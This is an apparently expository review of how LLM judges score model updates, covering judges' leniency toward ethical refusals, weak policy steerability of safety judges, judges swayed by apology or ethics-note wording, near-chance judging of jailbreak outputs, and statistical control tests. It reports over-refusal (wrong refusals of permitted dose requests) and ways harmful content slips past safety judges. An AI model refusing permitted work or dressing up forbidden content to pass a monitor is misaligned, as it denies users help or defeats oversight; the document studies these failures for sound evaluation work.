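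A classifier with 88% accuracy sorted the replies by whether they set a limit and why. An ethical refusal cites harm, the law or morality. A technical refusal cites something the model can't do, such as look up today's news. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of reply won, tied and lost. The penalty is the fall in the chance of winning, in percentage points, after adjusting for the reply's length, its similarity to the prompt and whether the other model also set a limit.

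| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers: won / tied / lost | 36 / 31 / 33 | 46 / 9 / 44 | 50 / 3 / 47 |
| Ethical refusals: won / tied / lost | 8 / 41 / 51 | 31 / 19 / 50 | 27 / 15 / 58 |
| Technical refusals: won / tied / lost | 16 / 39 / 46 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 24 / 9 / 66 |
| Penalty for an ethical refusal | 32 | 12 | 23 |
| Penalty for a technical refusal | 20 | 20 | 29 |

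Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons judged by users, 31% of those judged by GPT-4o and 27% of those judged by Llama. Technical refusals also leave the user without an answer, but GPT-4o penalised them as much as users did, and Llama penalised them more. The judges were therefore lenient only towards refusals that gave an ethical reason. Pasch calls this leniency *moderation bias*. Users were harder on ethical refusals than on technical ones.

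The win rates exaggerate the gap because users declared far more ties. Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o (50%) as with users (51%), so GPT-4o's extra wins correspond almost entirely to fewer ties. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama, while ordinary answers score between 50% and 52% with all three. The gap between users and the LLM judges on ethical refusals is then 6 to 12 points, much smaller than the fourfold difference in win rates suggests.

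Replies that raised an ethical concern but still answered did much better than refusals. Their penalty was 6 points with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama. An update that makes a model add cautions should therefore lower scores less than one that makes it refuse.

### Why neither side is the standard

Pasch doesn't claim that either the users or the judges are right. A refusal can protect a child or meet a legal duty even if the person asking dislikes it. The judges' leniency may come from training that rewards caution, but Pasch couldn't observe that training and treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

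There is also direct evidence that users' approval is a poor guide to what a model should decline. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine making requests with a benign or malicious motive, and collected 3,840 ratings of the replies. People preferred a full answer whichever motive they imagined. Among the alternatives, they disliked partial compliance least, where the reply gives general information without usable detail and never says that it is refusing. Partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Users of the health assistant might likewise prefer a vague paragraph about how doctors choose a dose to an open refusal, but that paragraph could leave out the referral to a pharmacist or doctor that the policy requires.

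Users' behaviour after a refusal is a different measure from their votes. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared cases in chat logs where a model refused a request once and answered a nearly identical one another time, to estimate how much a refusal lowers the chance that the user sends another message. Of 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. Continued use doesn't prove that a user was satisfied, because persistent users may be retrying the refused request, which is how Kireyev explains a positive estimate in one of those six combinations.

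Kireyev also objects that Pasch made no causal adjustment. Prompts that attract refusals differ from other prompts in ways that may affect the vote. This weakens the 32-point penalty as an estimate of how much a refusal itself affects users' votes. The objection matters less for the gap between users and judges, because both rated the same pairs.

Both of Pasch's judges date from 2024. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, tested newer judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) on 27,734 pairs of answers with human preferences. They automatically identified features that distinguish the two answers in a pair, then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning. Fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing helped an answer about 4 points less with Claude than with people,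 while the other two judges were closer to people. For inappropriate or harmful requests, the effect of fulfilling the request was about 6 points lower with both Claude and GPT-5.1 than with people.

Some newer judges therefore still lean towards refusals. These figures don't show whether the leaning has shrunk, because a 6-point gap on this measure can't be compared with the 20-point gap between users' and GPT-4o's penalties in Pasch's regression. Finding out would require repeating Pasch's comparison with current judges.

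Wedgwood and colleagues also found that, on legal questions from Reddit, people gave high ratings to automated replies that pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. The health assistant's refusal is similar in that it sends the user to a pharmacist, so a judge that approves of caution in general may still mark it down.

### Whether judges follow a policy that differs from their own

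The health team's informed prompt includes the dose rule, but that helps only if the judge applies it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges follow such instructions by having 13 judges, three built specifically for safety work, label requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The standard policy covered five topics, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation, and classed neutral information about most of them as safe.

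They then altered the policy in two ways. In one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. In the other, any mention of the five topics was unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm. Human annotators had already recorded the topic and severity of each request, which determined the correct label under every version.

The altered policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average. Their accuracy, measured against whichever policy was in the prompt, fell by up to 15 percentage points.

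Removing the policy from the prompt changed the judges' accuracy against the standard policy by no more than about two points, and sometimes raised it slightly. The judges seem to have learned a similar boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers in training, and to apply it whatever the prompt contains. High agreement with human labels is weak evidence that a judge follows a company's policy, because a judge that ignores the policy could score just as well.

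Alloula and colleagues ruled out a general inability to follow strange rules. When the prompt defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges labelled more than 95% of a set of sports texts correctly. Some judges still had difficulty when the rule clashed with what they had learned. Under the sports rule, all the original requests count as safe, including those that are unsafe by ordinary standards. Most judges labelled them correctly, but the Claude models and one small Cohere model got between 15% and 45% wrong.

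Steerability more than doubled when the judges sorted requests into categories 1 and 2, using the same definitions but with no mention of safety in the prompt. The judges could evidently apply the altered policies, and the word "unsafe" may have made them revert to the boundary they learned in training.

However, this study measures steerability by counting changed verdicts, whether or not the changes are correct. Neutral labels raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons under the altered policies, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1%. In another comparison, where the judges also assessed the responses and the policy treated any mention of a topic as unsafe, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%. A team can try neutral labels but has to check them on its own policy.

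Judges also differ in how steerable they are. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, but steerability was not reliably related to accuracy. All the judges had to answer without giving an explanation. In Pan and colleagues' tests of trade-offs, models that wrote out their reasoning almost never broke the stated rule, so doing the same might help here too.

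The judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) responded much more strongly. They read records of AI agents' actions and labelled them safe or unsafe. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as it should. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge in the study, changed 59% of its verdicts.

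The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Ambiguous cases made up half of the sample that Weng and colleagues drew from their main benchmark, but only about a tenth of the benchmark itself, and a lenient policy should change many of the verdicts on such cases. Relaxing a threshold is also a smaller departure from a judge's training than declaring a whole topic safe. It is also easier for a judge to shift its verdicts in the right direction than to get each label right. The health company's rule is closer to the altered policies in Alloula and colleagues' study, because it singles out particular drugs for reasons that may differ from the judge's own criteria.

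Weng and colleagues also reworded policies without changing their meaning, as three annotators confirmed. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the start changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than resending the same prompt did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the move changed no more verdicts than resending did, though resending alone changed 6.3% of them. Even version numbers and review notes attached to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts.

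The dose rule is an exception to a general duty to answer, so its position in the prompt could matter. The health team should use the same wording for both versions. The team can also test whether the judge follows the rule by reversing it, so that the assistant should name doses for listed drugs and decline for all others. A judge that follows the reversed rule should then reverse its verdict on every dose request. If it still approves the same refusals, it is applying its own policy.

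### Apologies and ethics notes

Judges can also respond to refusal wording in an answer that doesn't refuse. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 on answers to 576 safety-related prompts. They paired each answer with a copy that first apologised and said a chatbot couldn't respond, then gave the same answer in full. Since both versions gave the same answer, the judge should have called them equally safe.

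In a second test, they compared answers from two models, added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate changed. In both columns of the table, a positive number means that the judge favoured the apology.

| Judge | Same answer with and without the apology (net win rate, points) | Answers from two models (change in win rate, points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
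| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The comparison between two models is more relevant to an update, and the effect there was much smaller. When the answers differ in other ways, the judge has more evidence to base its choice on. But a shift of 13 to 15 points is still large compared with the difference a team might expect between two versions. The added sentence also declared a refusal as well as apologising, so the test can't separate a preference for polite wording from a tendency to accept the declaration as true.

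The judges agreed with human safety ratings 62% to 71% of the time, and those with higher agreement weren't necessarily less sensitive to apologies. A panel of three judges with different biases (Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) was still influenced by apologies, but less than most single judges were.

The health assistant would fail in the same way if it replied "I'm sorry, I can't advise on doses" and then named the dose. That reply breaks the policy, but a judge looking for signs of caution could pass it. A safety note at the end of an answer may have the same effect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a judge that accepted step-by-step help with a deceptive advertising campaign because a short section on ethics followed. This single case shows only that the error can happen.

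Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges more specific questions about what an answer contains. An apology can influence the verdict much less when the question is "Does this reply state a dose?" than when it is "Which reply is safer?"

### When the new version writes differently

A judge that works well on the old version's answers may do worse on the new version's, even if the policy stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in adversarial testing, where researchers try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Researchers usually validate safety judges on more ordinary answers, but these tests can produce strange or garbled text, and writing style also varies between models.

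One study collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four models and compared them with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The study also tested one judge, JailJudge, on answers from Llama-3.1-8B at every possible threshold for calling an answer harmful. Its score for ranking harmful answers above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attack types, where 0.5 is chance, so the threshold was not the main problem.

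The result that matters most for an ordinary update comes from requests that nobody had modified to get around a model's safety training. On these, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate on answers from a larger Gemma model. So the same judge can have different error rates for two models, as in Fiedler's tests on biology questions.

These accuracy figures don't apply to safety judging in general. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with that judge on 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%). The sample therefore leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, and it can't be used to measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed. The four judges were also specialised classifiers, not the large general models that many developers now use.

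Even so, the study gives a good reason not to rely on agreement between judges. For some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still consistently disagreed with the human labels. The health team should have people check the judge's verdicts on replies from both versions, including those that refuse in an unfamiliar way.

### Recognising a refusal is easier than rating it

Judges do much better when they only have to say whether a model refused. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had three judges assess translations and summaries of sensitive court material. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had refused (kappa of about 0.98) and less closely on whether it had added a disclaimer (kappa between 0.75 and 0.80). Their quality ratings agreed so loosely that the study excluded those ratings.

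LLM judges also agree well with people on refusals. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared two judges with an expert annotator on 1,540 responses and found a kappa above 0.89 for both.

*PowerBench* (2026) shows that the same judge can do well on refusals and poorly on harm. On 60 responses, its judge agreed with three human annotators about refusals roughly as well as they agreed with one another. On harm, it agreed with the majority 90% of the time, but only because 54 of the responses were harmless. It missed all six that the annotators had marked as harmful. The annotators often disagreed about harm themselves (their kappa was 0.42), so the judge's errors were partly due to the difficulty of the question.

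Counting refusals can still go wrong, mostly when a reply refuses without saying so. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that its judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often missed these implicit refusals. For the affected topics, the study instead measured whether replies contained biased or toxic content. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges sorted responses into three categories. They agreed substantially more on borderline responses when the categories were reduced to safe and unsafe.

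The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge. When *PowerBench* ran a second judge on 2,880 responses, the two judges disagreed on only 151 (5.2%). But the original judge labelled 133 of those as refusals and the second did not, so switching judges would have lowered the measured rate by about four percentage points.

Keeping the judge's task separate from the policy helps. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the judge received only the model's output, not its instructions, so that the label would describe what the model did rather than what it was supposed to do. The health team can do the same, since the reply alone is enough to tell whether it names a dose.

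The judge then applies the policy in a second step. *WildReward* (2026) uses a two-step prompt in which the judge decides whether the model refused and, if it did, whether the request was harmful. Refusing a harmful request counts as justified, and refusing a safe one counts as a false refusal. This design suits general safety testing but would fail for the health assistant, where the second step has to use the company's own list. Asking for the dose of a prescription drug isn't harmful by most standards, so a judge that considered only harm could mark every intended refusal as false.

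### The refusal tally for the health assistant

To test the dose rule in the invented example, the team writes 100 dose requests, separate from the 220 prompts it used for general quality. Before seeing any replies, a pharmacist uses the company's list to mark 60 requests the assistant should decline and 40 it should answer. The old version named a dose in all 100 cases.

The judge then reads each of the new version's replies, without seeing the policy, and records whether the reply names a dose. Another person checks the unclear ones. The new version declines 55 of the 60 requests it should decline and 10 of the 40 it should answer, for a total of 65.

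| New version's reply | Policy says decline | Policy says answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 55 correct refusals | 10 wrong refusals | 65 |
| Names a dose | 5 breaches of the rule | 30 permitted answers | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The total of 65 is of little use alone. It is only five more than the policy requires, which could make the update look slightly too cautious. In fact the new version made 15 mistakes, and some of them cancel in the total:

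$$65 - 60 = 10 - 5$$

Here the version wrongly refused 10 requests and gave 5 doses it should have withheld. A version that declined 40 of the 60 requests it should decline and 20 of the 40 it should answer would hit the target of 60 refusals exactly but make 40 mistakes.

The 10 wrong refusals are the quality loss, because the company allows answers about those medicines and the old version gave the dose. The 55 correct refusals are the intended change, even though they are no more useful to the people who asked than the wrong ones. The five replies that still name a listed drug's dose are cases where the intended change failed, and the team should report them separately because they may be the most serious problem.

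An overall judge could easily get this wrong in either direction. One that rewards helpfulness might mark down all 65 refusals, which would give 55 false alarms along with the 10 real losses. One that rewards caution might approve all 65, missing the 10 losses, and also mark down the 30 permitted answers. Both could make these errors while reading every reply correctly, because their standards don't distinguish the drugs on the list from the others.

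The team should also calculate the two error rates separately. The new version wrongly refuses 10 of 40 permitted requests, or 25%, and breaks the rule on 5 of 60, or about 8%. The combined accuracy of 85% depends on the team's choice of 60 and 40, which may not resemble real use. If 900 of every 1,000 real dose questions concerned medicines that aren't on the list, the same error rates would produce 225 wrong refusals and about eight breaches.

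The 25% comes from only 40 permitted requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. Mistakes by the judge would add to that uncertainty, and correcting for them requires a human-labelled sample. But the team can start fixing the problem without a precise rate, by reading the 10 wrong refusals to see whether they have something in common, such as a brand name that resembles one on the list.

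The 30 permitted answers also need a separate check, because the tally records only that the assistant named a dose and would count a dangerous dose the same as a correct one.

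## Testing the judge with control comparisons

Style and safety biases vary so much between judges and tasks that a team can't rely on published results to predict how its judge will score an update. It can test the judge with control comparisons, where it knows the right result in advance. In a null test, the true difference is zero, so the measured difference should be close to zero. In a positive control, one set of answers is worse in a known way, and the judge should score that set lower. In a style-only control, the team rewrites the old answers in the new style without changing their content, so any change in the score comes from the style.

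### Null tests, known losses and an equivalence bound

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) uses null tests and positive controls to check whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make its answers worse. Quantisation, one such technique, stores the model's weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. Another, early exit, skips the model's later layers. Neither is supposed to change the style of the answers, so Kaplan had an easier problem than a developer who deliberately shortens answers.

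The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the 220 prompts covered five subjects. The original model answered every prompt twice, and each modified version answered it once. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, seeing only the prompt and the answer. If the original's two answers to prompt $i$ get ratings $a_i$ and $b_i$ and the modified version's answer gets $m_i$, the score for that prompt is

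$$d_i = m_i - \frac{a_i + b_i}{2}$$

and the result is the mean of $d_i$ over all prompts.

Each prompt has a second original answer because a single one may be unusually bad, which would make every modified version look good on that prompt. In a pilot with one original answer per prompt, chance differences in the quality of the original answers accounted for about half of the variation in the scores. With two, they accounted for 12%.

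Comparing the original model's two answers with each other also provides a null test. Kaplan measured an average difference of −0.05 between them, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. Another null test used speculative decoding, in which a faster model proposes the next few words and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves its own output probabilities unchanged. The answers should be as good as before, so a difference suggests a software fault. This test exposed two faults during development. In the final run, the difference was 0.05 for Qwen but −0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B, with an interval that just excluded zero. Kaplan traced Llama's deficit to long, multi-step answers but couldn't explain it.

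As positive controls, Kaplan used two early-exit versions that had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests. This time they lost 1.07 and 1.67. The judge got the direction and order right, but the losses were about 1.8 and 1.6 times as large as predicted, which Kaplan attributes to harder prompts and more random sampling. The controls show that the judge detects large losses, but they are weaker evidence about small ones, because even the smaller known loss was about twice the 0.3 points that Kaplan treats as the smallest difference of practical interest.

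The 0.3 is the equivalence bound. Kaplan called two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% interval around the measured difference lay between −0.3 and 0.3, because a statistically non-significant result may just mean the test was too small to detect a difference. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of 0.3 or more and one against a gain of 0.3 or more. Kaplan fixed the bound before the main run so the results couldn't influence it.

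### How many prompts the test needs

If the scores $d_i$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the 95% interval for their mean extends on each side by

$$\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. Kaplan's $\sigma$ was 0.84 when the true difference was zero, so 220 prompts give an interval of ±0.11. Seventy would give ±0.20, and it would take about 1,100 to reach ±0.05. A team has to measure its own $\sigma$, which varies a lot with the subject. It was about 1.0 for prose in Kaplan's study and 2.0 for the hardest problems.

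An equivalence test can fail a version that is good enough. With 220 prompts, the 90% interval extends about 0.09 on each side, so the measured loss must be below 0.21 to pass. A version with a true loss of 0.2 would pass only slightly more than half the time, and one with a true loss of 0.3 would pass 5% of the time.

The bound applies only to the average. If 15 of the 220 answers each dropped by three points and the rest stayed the same, the mean would fall by just 0.2. Kaplan chose 0.3 partly because it was smaller than any effect the judge had flagged as noticeable in pilot tests. That doesn't show whether a reader would mind a drop of that size, so a team testing medical answers would need a better reason for its bound.

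More prompts help more than a more consistent judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 rated a fifth of the answers a second time, it gave the same rating in 86% of cases and was never more than one point off. The judge's own inconsistency had a standard deviation of 0.26 per rating, while the difference between two answers from the same model had one of 0.94. Kaplan puts the judge's share of the variance at 8%. Each difference contains two ratings, though, which makes the share about 15%:

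$$\frac{2 \times 0.26^2}{0.94^2} \approx 0.15$$

The conclusion survives either way, since most of the noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same prompt.

Kaplan also had some evidence on whether the ratings were right, which repeatability doesn't show. On the hardest problems, a program checked the final answers or ran the code. Answers it found correct had a mean rating of 6.07, compared with 2.45 for wrong ones, and no wrong answer got a 6 or 7. Claude Opus 5 also rated a tenth of the answers. Its ratings were 0.36 points lower on average, but it ranked the answers similarly.

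### What quantisation and early exit cost

The table gives the mean change in rating for Qwen. In one early-exit version, the model periodically recomputed the layers it had skipped.

| Subject | 4-bit | 3-bit | Early exit with recomputing | Early exit without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | +0.09 | −0.46 | −0.69 | −1.16 |
| Chinese prose | −0.16 | −0.91 | −0.66 | −1.04 |
| Short Python functions | −0.06 | −0.84 | −1.02 | −1.62 |
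| Arithmetic | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.44 | −1.24 |
| Hard maths and programming | +0.24 | −1.11 | −2.54 | −3.29 |
| All 220 prompts | +0.01 | −0.70 | −1.07 | −1.67 |

Over all the prompts, the 4-bit version was equivalent to the original, and the other three were clearly worse. Early exit with recomputing lost 0.7 points on English prose but 2.5 on hard problems, where the number of maths questions solved fell from 19 of 27 to 6. Testing only on English prose would have missed the larger loss. A loss measured on one model also doesn't predict the loss on another. At 3 bits, Llama lost 1.84 points overall and 3.11 on Python functions.

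The data don't fully support Kaplan's conclusion that the 4-bit version matched the original within 0.3 points in every subject. For Chinese prose, the 95% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.10, so a loss of more than 0.3 remains possible. The interval for hard problems is also too wide to support the conclusion. With 40 prompts per subject, some of these results are undetermined, and the study's own table lists them that way.

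The original model got the top rating of 7 on 68% of prompts, including every arithmetic prompt, so a modified version had little room to score higher. The judge could still mark down plain errors, and it rated all nine wrong arithmetic answers between 1 and 4. Kaplan's argument that the ratings can't measure arithmetic at all therefore seems too pessimistic.

### Do a judge's biases cancel?

Suppose the health assistant's team runs Kaplan's null test on the old version and gets a difference near zero. The team still doesn't know whether the judge penalises plain prose. Both sets of answers have the same style, so the bias × Δfeature term in the earlier decomposition is zero however large the bias is. A judge that takes two points off for plain prose would pass the test, as would a judge that gives every answer a 7.

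Kaplan acknowledges that the expected difference in a null test is zero for any judge, "however biased that judge might be", but also lists judge bias as a possible cause of a nonzero result. The expected difference could be nonzero only if the two samples were treated differently, for example if they were rated on different days and the judge changed in between. In pairwise judging, always showing the same sample first would also treat them differently, so a null test can reveal a judge's preference for position.

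A second paper, Kaplan's (2026) *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies the method to changes in a model's tendencies, such as how readily it complies with harmful requests. Kaplan makes the stronger claim that a judge needn't be more capable than the model it tests, because its biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change. Kaplan allows one exception, a change that lies entirely within the judge's blind spots.

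The decomposition shows why this isn't enough. The bias cancels only if the feature also stays the same, and the health assistant's update removed the bullet points. Kaplan's exception covers missed losses but not the false alarm that can result. The paper cites its null test as direct evidence that biases cancel, but that test compared samples from the same model, so no feature had changed.

Constant errors can also make a real change look smaller. Kaplan measured harmful medical advice with a classifier. On answers of known quality, it labelled every correct answer safe but only 77% of the harmful ones harmful. After one model was trained on harmful advice, the classifier labelled 54% of the model's answers to medical questions harmful. If it missed the same share of harmful answers here, the true figure was about 70%, and the classifier hid nearly a quarter of the change.

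Kaplan's experiments used a better safeguard than the argument suggests. They compared models trained on harmful answers to 6,000 medical questions with models given the same amount of training on correct answers to those questions. This control was needed because training on correct answers also changed behaviour. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after that training. A comparison with the untrained model would have made this fall look like an effect of the harmful answers too.

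Kaplan's October study also gives two examples of tests that miss a real change. In a preliminary run, the share of answers in which the model declined resources or access it didn't need fell by about 18 points, but the overall score across seven tendencies, including this one, fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. When harmful answers made up three-quarters of the training data, the same share hardly moved if the model reasoned before answering (−1.2 points) but fell by 30 points if it didn't. An equivalence result therefore applies only to the settings the team tested. If the health company plans to turn reasoning off to save money, it has to test the assistant with reasoning off.

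### Building a style-only control

To measure the effect of style, a team needs answers with the old content and the new style. Let $O$, $R$ and $N$ be the judge's mean scores for the old answers, the same answers rewritten, and the new version's answers. Then

$$N - O = (R - O) + (N - R)$$

The first bracket compares the same content in two styles, so it measures the effect of style. The second compares two sets of answers in the same style, so the style bias cancels, leaving the difference in quality. Xu and colleagues proved that separating quality from bias requires more structure than verdicts alone provide, and these comparisons supply it.

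For the health assistant, a 120-word answer has no room for the background in a long one, so the rewritten answers may drop what the company has agreed to give up, but they must keep all the required facts. $R - O$ therefore measures the effect of the whole intended change, including the permitted omissions, on the score.

If the rewriting loses a required fact, $R$ will be too low and the new version will look better than it is. A doctor or pharmacist should therefore list the required facts in each old answer before a language model rewrites it. A second model can then check that the rewritten answer keeps every listed fact and adds no others, since an extra fact would make the new version look worse. A program can compare the rewritten answers with the new version's answers for length and formatting. If the rewritten answers average 115 words and the new ones 80, the styles don't match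 and some of the bias remains.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar process to produce test material for judges. GPT-4o mini edited the answers, Gemini 3 Pro checked most of the edits, and human reviewers could accept, change or reject them. The reviewers accepted all the edits to essays and chat answers, but they had to change 14 of the 16 edits meant to plant violations in records of AI agents' actions. How much human checking the health team needs will depend on how well its model rewrites medical answers, so someone should read a random sample of the rewrites as well as every one the second model flags.

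Rewriting might change the score even when the style stays the same, for example because the rewriting model writes more smoothly than the old assistant. The team can test this by having the same model paraphrase some old answers in their original style. If rewriting alone has no effect, the score should not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* used a similar control, giving judges extra facts about the proposals they were scoring in some runs and irrelevant facts in the same format, as a placebo, in others. Based on this comparison, the study attributed the small effect of the extra facts to their format. It also reports that it would have overstated three of its effects without the placebos.

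### The health assistant's 220 prompts

In the invented example, the old version scores 5.6 and the new one 5.2 with the blind prompt. The team rewrites all 220 old answers in short, plain prose, checks them and has the same judge score them:

| Answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Old version | 5.6 |
| Old answers rewritten in short, plain prose | 5.1 |
| New version | 5.2 |

The rewriting lowers the score by 0.5, although the answers still contain every required fact. That is more than the whole drop of 0.4, and the new version scores 0.1 higher than the rewritten answers:

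$$-0.4 = -0.5 + 0.1$$

Suppose the differences between the new and rewritten answers have a standard deviation of 0.84, as in Kaplan's study. The 90% interval is then

$$0.1 \pm 1.645 \times \frac{0.84}{\sqrt{220}} \approx 0.01 \text{ to } 0.19$$

The interval lies inside the bound of 0.3, so by this test the new version is equivalent to the old one once the style is the same. The original drop looks like a false alarm. The team shouldn't read the 0.1 as an improvement, since slightly clumsy rewriting would have the same effect.

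The control doesn't show how much of the 0.5 is a real loss to readers who find a list easier to use. The 0.5 also applies only to the blind prompt. The informed prompt would probably deduct less, so the team would have to score the rewritten answers again with that prompt to get a figure for it.

Next the team runs a positive control, deleting one needed warning from each rewritten answer and changing nothing else. For example, a patient with a severe headache might not learn that a stiff neck and fever call for urgent care. The mean score falls only from 5.1 to 5.0.

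This means the equivalence result doesn't rule out missing warnings. A new version that dropped a warning from every answer would lose only 0.1 points with this judge, a third of the 0.3-point bound. If clearer wording also raised its score by 0.2, it would match the team's result of +0.1. The result only rules out a fall of 0.3 points in the judge's overall score, which missing warnings barely affect.

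A larger test wouldn't solve the problem. Kaplan's October study defines the smallest change a test can detect 80% of the time as 2.8 standard errors, which is about 0.16 points for the health team. If the new version dropped a warning from one answer in ten, the mean would fall by about 0.01. To detect that, the team would need

$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.84}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 55{,}000$$

prompts. It makes more sense to ask the judge directly whether each answer contains each warning on the list of required facts. That question needs its own positive control, in which the team counts how many of the 220 deletions the judge finds and how many complete answers it wrongly flags.

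### Planted defects in other studies

Deleting a warning is one way to plant a defect in an answer. With planted defects, nobody has to label the answers, because the edited one is worse by construction. *BabelJudge* builds its whole benchmark this way. It damages good answers by cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or adding repeated sentences, then asks the judge to choose between the original and the damaged copy. Qwen2.5-7B picked the original in 81.5% of its decided comparisons in English and 83.5% in Hindi. It preferred the copy with repeated sentences 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi, but with only ten source answers per language, such differences are uncertain.

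The defects have to match the developer's definition of a loss. *BabelJudge* counts cutting off the end of an answer as damage, but if the end of an old health answer is background, the developer wants it removed. The benchmark also deliberately uses obvious damage and doesn't cover subtler mistakes, so a judge can do well on it and still overlook a missing contraindication.

Dev and colleagues planted defects that reverse the correct verdict. Four judges then assessed ten altered answers from a benchmark about national security risks and were right 50% of the time on average, no better than guessing between two labels. On agent records, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 planted violations, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama model missed two each. On 16 records edited to remove violations, Gemini wrongly reported violations in four, and the others in one each. Opus was more prone to missing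 violations and Gemini to false alarms, though a few more records could change that.

The same study concludes that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrasing does, but most of the apparent sensitivity to layout could be ordinary disagreement with the expected scores. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges matched the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes. In the study's own null comparison, where the essays were resubmitted unchanged, they matched it only 37.5% of the time. A team should always run the unedited answers too and subtract those errors, as Lukassen and colleagues did in their tests of padding.

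Planting a defect at several rates also helps. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers in the training data from 1% to 100%. With reasoning off, a 25% share moved the measured tendency by 4.7 points, but with 30 groups of questions the test could reliably detect only changes of 8 points or more. The health team could test sets in which 5%, 10% and 25% of the answers lack a warning, and find the lowest rate its test detects.

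### Losses that people notice and tests miss

The idea that a compressed model can score well on benchmarks but be worse in use predates Kaplan's work. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, quantised a 103-billion-parameter model to 4 bits. Its scores on standard benchmarks fell by 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese, while human evaluators reported drops of 16.6% in French and 16.0% in Japanese on difficult, realistic prompts.

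The human and benchmark percentages measure different things. The human figures come from pairwise choices and measure how far the quantised model's win rate fell relative to 50%, so a drop of 16.6% means it won about 42% of comparisons, not that its answers were 16.6% worse. With 150 prompts per language, the win rate is also uncertain by about eight percentage points each way. The benchmarks probably did understate the damage, but by less than the figures suggest.

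The LLM judge in that study, GPT-4, did detect a loss. Averaged over four languages, the quantised model won about 44% of comparisons according to GPT-4 and 45% according to people. They agreed less within individual languages, which shows that a judge can match people on average and still be wrong about a particular group of users. In Spanish, the model's win rate was 42% according to GPT-4 and 48% according to people. On an easier set of prompts in Japanese, people slightly preferred the quantised model (51%), while GPT-4 gave it 42%.

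LLM judges did worse in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well quantised models explain their own answers. Forty-eight participants rated the explanations for coherence and trustworthiness, and quantisation lowered their ratings by up to 8.5%. The LLM judges mostly agreed with one another, but their ratings correlated only weakly with people's, sometimes negatively, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges may rely on surface features such as fluency and length when the differences are subtle.

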